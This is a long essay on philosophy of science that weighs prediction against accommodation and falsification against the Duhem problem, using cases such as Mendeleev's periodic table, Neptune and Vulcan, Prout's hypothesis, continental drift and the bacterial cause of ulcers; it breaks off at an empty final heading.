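Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny bases a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie has all the data before she proposes hers. If we can examine both theories and calculate their Akaike scores, it does not matter that Penny predicted some of the data. If we know neither what the theories say nor how the two scientists reached them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. This seems right, and it explains why prediction is better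 than accommodation in some cases and only as good in others.

### Mendeleev's elements

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published his first periodic table in 1869. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight, so that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. He predicted that undiscovered elements would fill some of the gaps, including three with atomic weights of 45, 68 and 70. Chemists later discovered scandium, gallium and germanium, with atomic weights of about 44.6, 69.2 and 72.

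Maher and Peter Lipton cite this as a case where prediction counted for far more than accommodation. In Lipton's words, "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions". Both point to the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev in 1882, after the discovery of gallium and scandium. But Scerri and Worrall checked the citation and found that it mentions no new elements. It praises the regularities among the known ones, and Mendeleev shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but predicted no new elements.

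Mendeleev's record was also less impressive than the famous cases suggest. Scerri and Worrall cite a list of nine further predictions, of which five succeeded and four failed, so including the three famous successes gives eight out of twelve. In a comment on Oxford University Press's blog, Scerri counts nine successes out of eighteen. The total depends on which entries in Mendeleev's many tables one treats as predictions. One failure was "coronium", which turned out to be ionised iron. In 1904 Mendeleev also declared it impossible to deny that there were elements lighter than hydrogen, and calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for one that he thought made up the ether. Even his successes contained errors. He expected gallium's melting point to lie between those of aluminium and indium, both well above 100°C, but it melts at 30°C.

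Historians disagree about how much Mendeleev's predictions influenced chemists. Brush concluded from nineteenth-century journals and textbooks that the periodic law attracted little attention until the discovery of gallium. He thought that a predicted element counted for more than a known one, "But not thirty-one times as much!" Scerri and Worrall reply that 132 of the 197 articles in Brush's sample that mention the law do not mention the successful predictions. They also argue that finding a place for argon, which nobody had predicted, helped Mendeleev's table as much as any prediction did. But Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, found that the predictions of new elements were the main reason chemists in Denmark were attracted to the system.

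Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing about Mendeleev's prediction, so he could just as easily have found it before 1869. Scerri and Worrall think it would be "frankly bizarre" to say that gallium would then have supported the table significantly less. They would be right if everyone could see exactly what Mendeleev's law implied. But they also point out that he never stated the law precisely and drew up about sixty-five different tables. His usual method, averaging the atomic weights of an element's four neighbours, gives 70.9 for gallium, but he published "about 69" without explaining the change. Because he published that figure before gallium was discovered, he can't have adjusted it to match the measured atomic weight, as chemists would have had good reason to suspect if they had already known that weight.

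General relativity left much less room for such suspicions. Einstein may have had Mercury in mind when he chose his equations, but once he published them, any competent physicist could check that they contained nothing he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit. The date of a prediction is more useful when other scientists cannot tell how much freedom the theorist had.

A prediction can also influence the people who test it. According to STEM Learning (2016), Lecoq de Boisbaudran first reported that gallium had a density of 4.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Mendeleev, who expected 6.0, got him to check, and the new figure was 5.9. The correction was sound, but an observer who knows what result to expect may keep correcting errors until he gets it. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated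 if the theory was built to accommodate them. So when the hypothesis came first, we have less reason to suspect that the theorist fitted it to the data, but more reason to check how the observers got their results.

This is also why it matters if a scientist pretends to have predicted data that she had already collected, a case discussed in *State of the field*. The lie does not change how well her hypothesis fits the data, but it gives readers false evidence about how she arrived at the hypothesis. Preregistration makes it harder to lie in this way.

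## Does a failed test finish a hypothesis?

Popper held that failing a test is usually final for a hypothesis, though passing one never is. In section 82 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he wrote that in general "we regard an inter-subjectively testable falsification as final", provided it has been well tested. By "inter-subjectively testable" he meant that other people can check it. He therefore let a theory's corroboration turn from positive to negative "but not vice versa".

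For Popper, a theory is refuted only when scientists find a conflicting effect that others can reproduce, and the claim that describes the effect passes tests of its own. A few stray observations are not enough. A family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", because anyone could go and look. A refutation also rules out only the theory that failed, not later theories that resemble it. Popper was willing to count Einstein's theory of photons as corroborated, although it resembles Newton's refuted theory that light consists of particles.

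### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a difficulty for any such rule thirty years earlier. He argued that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, explains why with Newton's theory, which consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity. These four laws imply nothing about where an astronomer will see a planet. To get a prediction, she has to add auxiliary assumptions, for example that only gravity acts on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than they are. If N stands for Newton's laws, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation, a failed test has this form:

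If N and A are both true, then O. But not O. Therefore N and A are not both true.

Logic goes no further than that. As Duhem put it, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus, then the outermost known planet, strayed from its calculated path. Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within 52 minutes of arc (just under a degree) of the predicted position. Le Verrier then tried the same remedy for Mercury, whose perihelion was advancing too fast. He proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. The discrepancy was tiny, about 41 seconds of arc per century by Simon Newcomb's figure of 1898, and it seemed much more likely that some detail was wrong than that Newton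 was. Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's and accounted for the discrepancy. Before astronomers looked for the two planets, they could not have told by logic alone that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

Duhem thought that scientists have to make such choices by "good sense". When Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the rival particle theory. He could have saved it by changing an auxiliary assumption, but Duhem thought it would have been unreasonable to hold out. Gillies agrees, though he regards good sense as a starting point for further analysis rather than a solution. Duhem's own career illustrates the trouble with relying on good sense, since he was an outstanding logician and yet rejected atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

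The philosopher W. V. Quine later went further than Duhem, claiming that every test puts all our knowledge at risk. Gillies replies that Adams and Le Verrier relied on many assumptions about planets but on none about whether bees make honey from nectar. He also thinks that some hypotheses in physics can be refuted on their own. If enough observed positions of a planet do not lie on an ellipse, Kepler's first law is false, whatever we think about gravity. Duhem's problem is smaller in such cases but remains, because the astronomer still has to assume that her telescope is reliable.

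### An experiment that physicists did not believe

Sometimes scientists blame the observation itself. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for differences in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists then thought carried light. They found none, which is what Einstein's later theory of relativity predicts. In 1925 Dayton Miller repeated the experiment, found a slight difference, and told the American Physical Society that he had refuted Einstein, but he did not persuade his audience.

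The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade complained in 1983 that the physicists "should instantly have abandoned the theory" or at least treated it as provisional. In *Finding the flaw in falsifiability*, Crease answers that suspending Einstein's theory because of one contrary experiment would have been irrational when hundreds of others agreed with Michelson and Morley. He thinks the episode shows that Popper's principle is mistaken, and that the physicists were right to trust a gut feeling that something was wrong.

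Crease is right about the physicists, but the case is a weaker objection to Popper than he suggests. Popper required a reproducible effect, and an effect that hundreds of similar experiments fail to show is unlikely to qualify. Miller's result is more of a problem for people who quote Popper without that condition, as Broad and Wade in effect did. The case also shows that someone has to decide when an observation is good enough to count, and that the theory's standing will influence the decision. An equally slight effect might have been enough to reject a theory that nobody had much reason to trust.

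### Popper's rule against rescues

Popper knew that a determined person can save any theory by adding an auxiliary assumption, changing a definition, doubting the experimenter's competence, or doubting the theorist who derived the prediction. He conceded that logic forbids none of this, so he proposed a rule of method that scientists should accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to refute, or at least no harder.

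His example of a bad rescue was a response to the Michelson–Morley experiment. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had kept the ether by supposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move through it, just enough to hide the expected effect. Popper wrote in 1934 that this assumption had no testable consequences of its own. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was wrong, Popper admitted the mistake and claimed instead that the assumption was less testable than Einstein's theory. Popper misjudged one of the most famous rescues in physics, so working scientists will sometimes find the rule hard to apply too.

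Neptune and Vulcan both pass Popper's test, because anyone with a good telescope could check whether there was a planet at the stated place. Scientists can use his rule to decide which ways of rescuing a theory are worth trying, but it doesn't cover what to do when a rescue that passes the test fails. Astronomers who could not find Vulcan went on using Newton's theory for decades, and it is hard to say that they should have stopped.

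### Judging a series of theories

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought the astronomers were right. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, quotes the passage from section 82 and calls the view behind it naive, because it treats refuting a theory as the same thing as rejecting it. In his view, Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory, but nobody had a reason to reject the theory until Einstein's was available. He concluded that "there must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory".

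One of his reasons was that the observations in a test also depend on theories. Suppose a radio telescope tracks objects invisible to the eye, and their positions contradict our best theory of gravity. We could reject either the theory of gravity or our theory of how radio telescopes work, because the experiment shows only that the two are inconsistent. Lakatos also pointed out that every theory faces some contrary evidence from the start, so a strict rule would throw out all of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift during the year, but the shift was too small for instruments to detect until 1838, nearly three centuries later.

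Lakatos therefore proposed to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which the supporters change when a prediction fails. Lakatos imagined a Newtonian who finds that a planet has departed from its predicted orbit. The Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is disturbing it. When telescopes fail to find that planet, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides it and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, he questions the theory behind its instruments.

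This sounds like the behaviour Popper complained of in Adler and the Marxists, but Lakatos thought it could be excellent science. A programme is progressive if each change predicts something new and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that other people have already discovered. By this standard the Neptune hypothesis was a great success. The Vulcan hypothesis also led to a new prediction, but that one failed. Lakatos said that Marxists explained the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956 only after they happened.

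Lakatos's proposal improves on Popper's rule because it takes into account whether the rescue worked, but it is much less help to someone deciding when to stop rescuing a theory. Lakatos let a programme survive on occasional successes, and he thought an experiment comes to look crucial only with hindsight, often decades later. He also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, as he believed William Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights had done. So a scientist whose last three rescues have failed can always say the fourth will succeed. Popper also saw some value in this stubbornness. In a 1940 footnote that Lakatos quotes, he wrote that without a "dogmatic attitude of sticking to a theory" we would give theories up before discovering their strength.

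### Money in the bank

In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that it is rational to defend a theory after a failed test only if the theory has "money in the bank", a record of successful risky predictions. A theory builds this record by predicting facts that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory contained no truth. The defence must also be honest, meaning that changes to the theory should grow out of its central ideas and lead to new predictions that succeed.

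Meehl proposed an index to measure the record. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the formula, which multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1:

corroboration = closeness × riskiness.

Closeness is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the range of values that seemed plausible beforehand. Riskiness, which Meehl called intolerance, is 1 minus the width of the prediction as a fraction of the same range. The average over many experiments gives the theory's track record. Suppose a theory predicts that somebody's IQ is between 111 and 114, and that plausible scores run from 55 to 145, a range of 90 points. A vaguer theory predicts only that the score is above 100.

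| Prediction | Actual score | Closeness | Riskiness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 to 114 | 112 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 111 to 114 | 117 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Above 100 | 117 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 111 to 114 | 69 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

When the score is 117, the bold theory is strictly refuted and the vague one is right, yet the bold theory does much better on the index. This seems fair, since its prediction was only three points off. In the last row, the bold theory is wrong by 42 points and still does better than a vague theory that was correct. The index gives too much credit to theories that miss by a long way.

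Meehl put so much weight on risk because of what he saw in his own field, psychology. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he observed that better measurements make tests harder to pass for a theory in physics, which usually predicts a number, and easier for one in psychology, which usually predicts only that two groups will differ in a certain direction. With enough people, a study will find a difference between almost any two groups in almost everything it measures. In a sample of thousands, men and women gave significantly different answers to all but 43 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire. A worthless theory that predicts the direction of a difference therefore has about an even chance of success. Psychologists often describe such a success as rejecting the "null hypothesis" that there is no difference, which sounds like Popper's falsification. The blog post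 *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026) objects that this is not falsification in Popper's sense, because the researchers reject a straw man and not the theory they favour.

Meehl's condition explains why it was sensible to look for Vulcan. Newton's theory had a superb record, which the discovery of Neptune had recently improved. But the condition is too strict as a rule about which theories people may work on. Copernicus's theory had few risky successes when astronomers failed to find the shift in the stars' positions that it predicted, and his followers were right to answer that the stars might be very far away. The condition is better as advice about how much to trust a theory that has just failed a test.

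### Dividing the blame

Bayes' rule can express that advice in numbers. In an example with invented probabilities, an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption that there is no unseen planet near the Sun a probability of 0.6, before anyone notices the extra motion of Mercury's perihelion. She treats the two as independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If both are true, the extra motion cannot occur. Suppose that the other three combinations all make it equally probable. When she observes the motion, she has to rule out the combination in which both are true and scale up the probabilities of the other three until they add up to 1.

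| Combination | At first | After the motion is observed | After a search finds no planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, no unseen planet | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, unseen planet | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Newton wrong, no unseen planet | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Newton wrong, unseen planet | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The astronomer should now expect to find a planet. The same failure would be much worse for a theory with less prior support. If she had started with a probability of 0.3 for the theory, it would have fallen by half, to 0.15, and that of the auxiliary assumption would have fallen only to 0.51. The prior probability represents what Meehl called a theory's "money in the bank".

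The last column shows what happens if she then makes a search that would find nine out of ten such planets, and finds nothing. Her confidence in Newton's theory drops to 0.36, although she has learned nothing new about Mercury, because that confidence had depended on the missing planet. This result is not final in Popper's sense, since her confidence would go back up to 0.9 if another astronomer found the planet.

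The result depends heavily on the assumption that the three remaining combinations make the motion equally probable. Suppose instead that a new rival theory of gravity predicts exactly this motion, making it fifty times more probable if Newton is wrong than if he is right and there is an unseen planet. The probability of Newton's theory would then fall from 0.9 to about 0.07 before anyone searched for the planet. This supports Lakatos's view that a failed test counts most against a theory when a better one is available.

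### Guide or description?

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, argues that falsification means eliminating a theory because it makes the evidence vastly less probable than a rival does, not because the evidence contradicts it. He thinks this solves Duhem's problem, because we can treat each theory and its auxiliary assumptions as one package and compare the packages. As with Howson's two rival theories, having to adjust an assumption to fit the data counts against the package.

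For Neptune, Costa follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes and compares an unseen planet with the possibility that the errors in Uranus's predicted positions were just noise. The Bayes factor in favour of the planet is

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²].

Here z measures how well the errors match the pattern that the planet would cause, and λ compares the pull it might plausibly have with the noise in the measurements. The first term is a penalty for adding a planet with an adjustable pull. If λ is 99, a good match with z = 5 favours the planet by about 24,000 to 1, whereas a poor match with z = 1 counts against it by about 6 to 1. Costa does not put the real observations of Uranus into the formula. The formula also assumes that we already know the planet's position, which Adams and Le Verrier had to work out from the same errors. Both hypotheses assume Newton's laws, so comparing them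 cannot show that astronomers were right to keep those laws.

The Mercury calculation does compare two theories of gravity. Costa takes the unexplained motion to be 43 seconds of arc per century, with an error of 0.5. He assumes that any shift Vulcan caused in Mercury's perihelion has a standard deviation of 20. On these figures, the evidence favours Einstein's theory over Newton's theory with Vulcan by about 400 to 1. When he also treats the failure to find Vulcan as a measurement of zero shift with an error of 5, the Bayes factor rises to about 6 × 10^17.

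The Bayes factor of 6 × 10^17 depends heavily on the error of 5, which is Costa's estimate, not a measurement, of how much the failed searches tell us. If we double the error to 10, the factor falls to about 1.8 million, which still strongly favors Einstein's theory. Astronomers in the 1890s could not have done this calculation, because they did not have that theory. They could compare Newton's theory only with the possibility that some other law was true, which gives no definite probability to 43 seconds or to any other value. The calculation also still requires Duhem's good sense, in choosing the prior probabilities and deciding which packages to compare.

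So Costa's figures are better as a description of the fall of Newton's theory than they would have been as a guide at the time. The simpler calculation with four combinations is more useful in practice, because part of what it teaches does not depend on the invented numbers. Once the theory and the auxiliary assumption cannot both be true, the way to find out whether the theory is in trouble is to test the assumption separately. If the assumption turns out to be true, the theory is false, however probable it was at first. Astronomers tested the assumption this way, without any such calculation, when they pointed their telescopes at the sky near the Sun.

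## Do rejected theories return, and what does that show?

Nobody ever found Vulcan, and nothing has restored Newton's theory as an exact account of gravity. But scientists have revived other theories long after rejecting them, which seems to contradict Popper's rule that a well-tested refutation is final. Whether these revivals contradict the rule depends on why scientists rejected the theory and how much of it they revived. A test may have been faulty, or an auxiliary assumption false. Critics may have dismissed the theory because nobody could explain how it worked. Or the "revived" theory may have been a new one that resembled the old.

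### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 William Prout, an English doctor, published an anonymous paper on the weights of atoms. Chemists could not weigh a single atom, but they could work out how heavy each kind was compared with hydrogen from the proportions in which elements combine. Prout's figures were all multiples of hydrogen's weight. *Elements and Atoms*, Le Moyne College's annotated collection of historical papers, distinguishes two hypotheses in Prout's work. One is that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's. The other, from a second paper in 1816, is that hydrogen is the basic material of all the elements.

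Prout's evidence was too rough to support either. He gave potassium a weight of 40, but a measurement error of 1% would have allowed anything from 39.6 to 40.4. He gave chlorine exactly 36, and better measurements later put it near 35.5. In the 1840s the Swiss chemist Charles Marignac suggested that the true unit might be half the weight of hydrogen, and in the late 1850s Jean-Baptiste Dumas allowed quarters as well. Each change made the hypothesis less risky. If chemists could measure weights to within 0.05, an element with a randomly chosen weight had a 10% chance of fitting Prout's original rule, 20% if halves were allowed and 40% if quarters were.

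In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860), the Belgian chemist Jean Stas reported that he had begun with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's law. He determined the weight of the same element in several ways, so that an error in one method would show up in another. Lead fitted the law when he calculated its weight from carbon's, but not when he used nitrogen's or sulphur's. After years of work, he concluded that the law was "a pure illusion" and that the weights of the elements had no common divisor.

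Marignac accepted the measurements but not the conclusion. He thought imperfect methods might still explain the differences, and speculated that some mass might disappear when the basic material condensed into atoms. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages over atoms of different weights. Lakatos writes in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Crookes's theories about how to separate such atoms failed, and that the idea made no progress for a generation.

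Crookes was right about the averages. After 1910 Frederick Soddy and Ernest Rutherford developed the idea of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight but behave alike in chemical reactions. Aston (1919) reported that chlorine consists of at least two isotopes. Their weights are close to 35 and 37, and the lighter kind makes up about three quarters of the atoms, which gives an average near 35.5. Stas and his opponents had shared a false auxiliary assumption, that a chemically pure sample contains atoms of only one weight. Soddy compared their precise measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

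Only the broader idea behind Prout's law returned, that heavy atoms are made of units very like hydrogen's nucleus. Those units are protons and neutrons, and only the protons are hydrogen nuclei. Even the weights of single isotopes are not exact multiples of hydrogen's. A helium atom weighs about 0.7% less than four hydrogen atoms, because energy escapes when the particles in its nucleus bind together, and mass goes with it. Marignac's speculation was therefore a good one, but Stas was also right that the elements, as chemists weigh them, have no common divisor.

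Lakatos held that "there never was any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme". He presented Prout as someone who knew of many anomalies and blamed them on impure chemicals, but admitted in a footnote that Prout had denied there were any. He also acknowledged that the solution was a by-product of a distant line of research. A chemist in 1870 therefore had good reason to disbelieve Prout's law and work on something else. It was still useful that some chemists kept trying to save it. The argument over it gave chemists a reason to measure atomic weights much more accurately. *The Value of Vague Ideas in the Development of the Periodic System* (Vogt 2021) uses Prout's hypothesis as an example of a vague idea that helped chemistry despite early anomalies.

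### Particles of light

Newton thought that light consists of particles that obey the same mechanics as other bodies. This explains why a ray bends when it enters water. The water attracts the particles and speeds them up in the direction perpendicular to the surface, while their speed along the surface stays the same. If we measure both angles from the perpendicular, it follows that

speed in water / speed in air = sin(angle in air) / sin(angle in water),

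which is about 1.33. On the wave theory, light bends because it slows down, and the ratio is the other way up, about 0.75. Foucault's finding of 1850 that light is slower in water therefore contradicted Newton's theory on a point where the two theories differed sharply.

Physicists already had other reasons to prefer waves. At the start of the nineteenth century, Thomas Young's two-slit experiment had produced the bands expected from overlapping waves. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory for a prize in Paris. Siméon Poisson, a judge who favoured particles, deduced from it that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which he thought absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. By 1850 it was clearly reasonable to reject Newton's particle theory.

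In 1905 Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, later called photons. Each packet has energy *hf*, where *f* is the frequency of the light and *h* is Planck's constant. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, and if an electron needs energy *W* to escape, the fastest ones should leave with energy *hf* − *W*. Brighter light should release more electrons but not faster ones. Millikan confirmed the equation by 1916 but still rejected the packets. Most physicists accepted them only after Compton's work on X-rays in 1923.

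Einstein's photons differ greatly from Newton's particles. They do not speed up in water, so the claim that Foucault refuted in 1850 is still false. Their energy depends on frequency, which is a property of waves. Even when a lamp is so dim that photons pass through Young's slits one at a time, the bands gradually build up. Popper was therefore right to treat the photon theory as a different theory on "a kindred line of thought".

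This defence of Popper's rule is a little too easy. A revived theory nearly always differs from the original, and if any difference makes it a new theory, no refuted theory can return. The rule then forbids only a return to exactly the same claims. It doesn't help scientists decide whether to keep working on the broader idea, which is the decision they may have got wrong in geology and medicine.

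### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The physicist James Trefil lists five kinds of evidence Wegener offered. The coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and some rock formations seem to continue from one side to the other. The same fossil species turn up on both sides. Debris from ancient glaciers suggested that continents had moved relative to the poles. And two surveys seemed to show that Greenland was moving away from Europe.

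Geologists replied that Wegener had misidentified some of the rocks, and that with so many formations in Europe and North America, a few were bound to match. They explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. The errors in the Greenland surveys were larger than the movement they were supposed to show. Wegener's manner also hurt his case. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes the geologist Philip Lake, who complained in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause".

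The best-known objection to continental drift was that nothing could move a continent. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Continental Drift Was Considered Pseudoscience* (2012), Wegener answered by suggesting six mechanisms. Harold Jeffreys argued, correctly, that the forces Wegener relied on were far too weak to push continents through solid ocean floor. But not knowing how something happened doesn't show that it didn't happen. Doctors, for example, knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how.

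The historian Naomi Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, denies that the lack of a mechanism was the real reason for rejecting continental drift, or that geology was not yet ready for the theory. The heat produced by radioactive rocks had cast doubt on the older theory that mountains formed as the Earth cooled and shrank. It was also hard to explain how land bridges could have sunk, because continents consist of light rock that floats on denser rock, and the bridges would have been made of light rock too. In 1926 the geologist Chester Longwell wrote that drift "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas".

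The evidence that changed geologists' minds came mostly from the ocean floor. Harry Hess had suggested that molten rock rises along mid-ocean ridges, hardens and moves outwards on both sides. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and cooling rock records its direction. If Hess was right, the rocks on the two sides of a ridge should have matching magnetic stripes. Scientific American's *Science Improves When People Realize They Were Wrong* describes how Xavier Le Pichon saw new magnetic data in the spring of 1966, just after defending a doctoral thesis that used heat-flow measurements to argue against Hess. He went home and told his wife, "The conclusions of my thesis are wrong." He decided that something must be wrong with the heat-flow data or his interpretation of them. Within two years he helped establish plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists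 of large moving plates.

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, call plate tectonics "quite different" from Wegener's theory. In plate tectonics the ocean floor moves too, so continents do not have to plough through it, and Jeffreys's objection no longer applies. Wegener also wrongly thought that the continents' average height would increase over time, and he greatly overestimated how fast Greenland was moving. But his central claim, that the continents were once together and have moved apart, is true, so his theory returned much more fully than Prout's or Newton's.

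Trefil thinks scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift". If he means they were right not to believe it, he has a good case, since the data were poor and the mechanism was wrong. But the accepted theories also had serious problems, so there was a good case for working on drift too. Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that it was irrational to dismiss drift as unworthy of pursuit. Some geologists did dismiss it that way. According to Smithsonian magazine, older ones warned newcomers that any interest in the theory would ruin their careers.

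### Bacteria in the stomach

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. From the nineteenth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused them, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported no bacteria. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in patients' stomachs, and it turned out to be the major cause of ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In the usual account, Palmer's study set the bacterial hypothesis back by thirty years.

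Palmer's study was a faulty test. Pathologists stain tissue to make bacteria visible under a microscope. Palmer used the ordinary stain, hematoxylin and eosin, which shows the structure of tissue very well but shows this kind of bacterium poorly. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, asked whether Palmer could have known better. Freedberg and Barron, in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited, had reported finding spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the ordinary stain was unsuitable.

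The size of Palmer's study made it look more convincing than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that bacteria commonly live in the stomach lining, and a probability of 0.2 to the possibility that Palmer's stain cannot show them. If the stain works, 1,180 negative results practically rule out the hypothesis. If it does not, the results would be negative whether or not there were bacteria. The probability of the hypothesis therefore falls to

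(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7),

or about 0.08. A doctor who has read Freedberg and Barron might put the chance that the stain fails at 0.8, and then the probability falls only to about 0.26. Examining ten times as many people would hardly change either figure, because every sample would share the same fault. Popper required that a refutation be well tested itself, and Palmer's was not.

But Palmer may not have had much influence. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail. Words containing "acid" appeared about fifteen times per paper on average, and words containing "bacter" less than once every two papers. The search left out papers in other languages and any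 the database had not labelled correctly, but it strongly suggests that most researchers had given up on bacteria as a cause before Palmer published.

They had some good reasons. One early researcher had blamed the wrong bacterium, and others could not repeat his results. Another, Edward Rosenow, thought that bacteria spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected parts. Others could not repeat his experiments either, and it became clear that people could carry such infections and stay healthy. Meanwhile, surgeons found that they could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. During the Second World War, ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress.

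The success of acid-reducing treatments was weaker evidence against a bacterial cause of ulcers than it seemed. According to Science-Based Medicine, when Warren and Marshall proposed their bacterial hypothesis, these treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on a placebo, but ulcers tended to return when patients stopped treatment. Reducing acid would help even if bacteria caused the initial damage to the lining, as long as acid made that damage worse. The relapses fit the bacterial hypothesis rather better than the theory that acid alone causes ulcers.

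Šešelja and Straßer conclude, persuasively, that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. Doctors could reasonably doubt it, but there was an obvious and fairly cheap way to test it again. The theory that returned kept the general claim that bacteria cause ulcers, but with a different bacterium living in a different place. The new theory is also incomplete. Duggan and Duggan (2006), in *The possible causes of the pandemic of peptic ulcer*, argue that *Helicobacter pylori* does not adequately explain why ulcers became so common around 1900 and then declined.

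### How many rejected theories come back?

People with unpopular theories like to cite Wegener. His story shows that a rejected theory can be largely right, but not how likely that is. Suppose historians can name 20 rejected theories that returned. That would be one in ten if scientists have rejected 200 theories altogether, but one in a thousand if they have rejected 20,000. Lists of vindicated ideas leave out the rejected theories that never returned, most of which get no popular articles.

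Radomski and colleagues think it is "quite rare" for scientists to abandon or ignore a good hypothesis, and name continental drift, Gregor Mendel's genetics and the bacterial theory of ulcers as the most prominent cases. They suggest that a community usually splits over a promising hypothesis instead of dropping it. This is plausible, but it rests on well-known examples, not a count. To measure how often theories return, one would have to take a random sample of the hypotheses that scientists had rejected by, say, 1900, and count those that scientists accept now.

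The closest thing to such a study samples theories in general. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then drew 40 of the 1,046 entries he found at random. Scientists still accept 32, including atoms, enzymes and quarks. They dispute five, including the multiverse, and have abandoned three. In an earlier sample of 40 theories, Mizrahi classed 15% as abandoned.

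Three out of forty is 7.5%, but with a sample this small the true share could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 20%. A more serious problem is that modern dictionaries mostly contain what scientists now believe. They have entries for phlogiston and caloric, as Mizrahi points out, but not for every forgotten theory. A dictionary of physics from 1890 would have made the physics of its day look just as secure, with the ether listed as an accepted entity.

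Mizrahi also took fifty search results for the word "posit" in life sciences articles published since 1982 and found 32 entities that scientists currently accept. He compared this number with a well-known list of twelve abandoned entities. The comparison means very little, because he could have lengthened his own list by looking at more results.

Returns of rejected theories would be hard to count, as one of Mizrahi's three abandoned items illustrates. The ether and absolute space are clear enough cases, but the third item is epigenesis, the old theory that an embryo's organs form gradually instead of being present from the start. Biologists have given up the special vital forces that some of its supporters believed in, but they fully accept that organs form gradually. Whether epigenesis was abandoned, survived or returned depends on which of its claims one counts as the theory.

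### What past errors tell us about present theories

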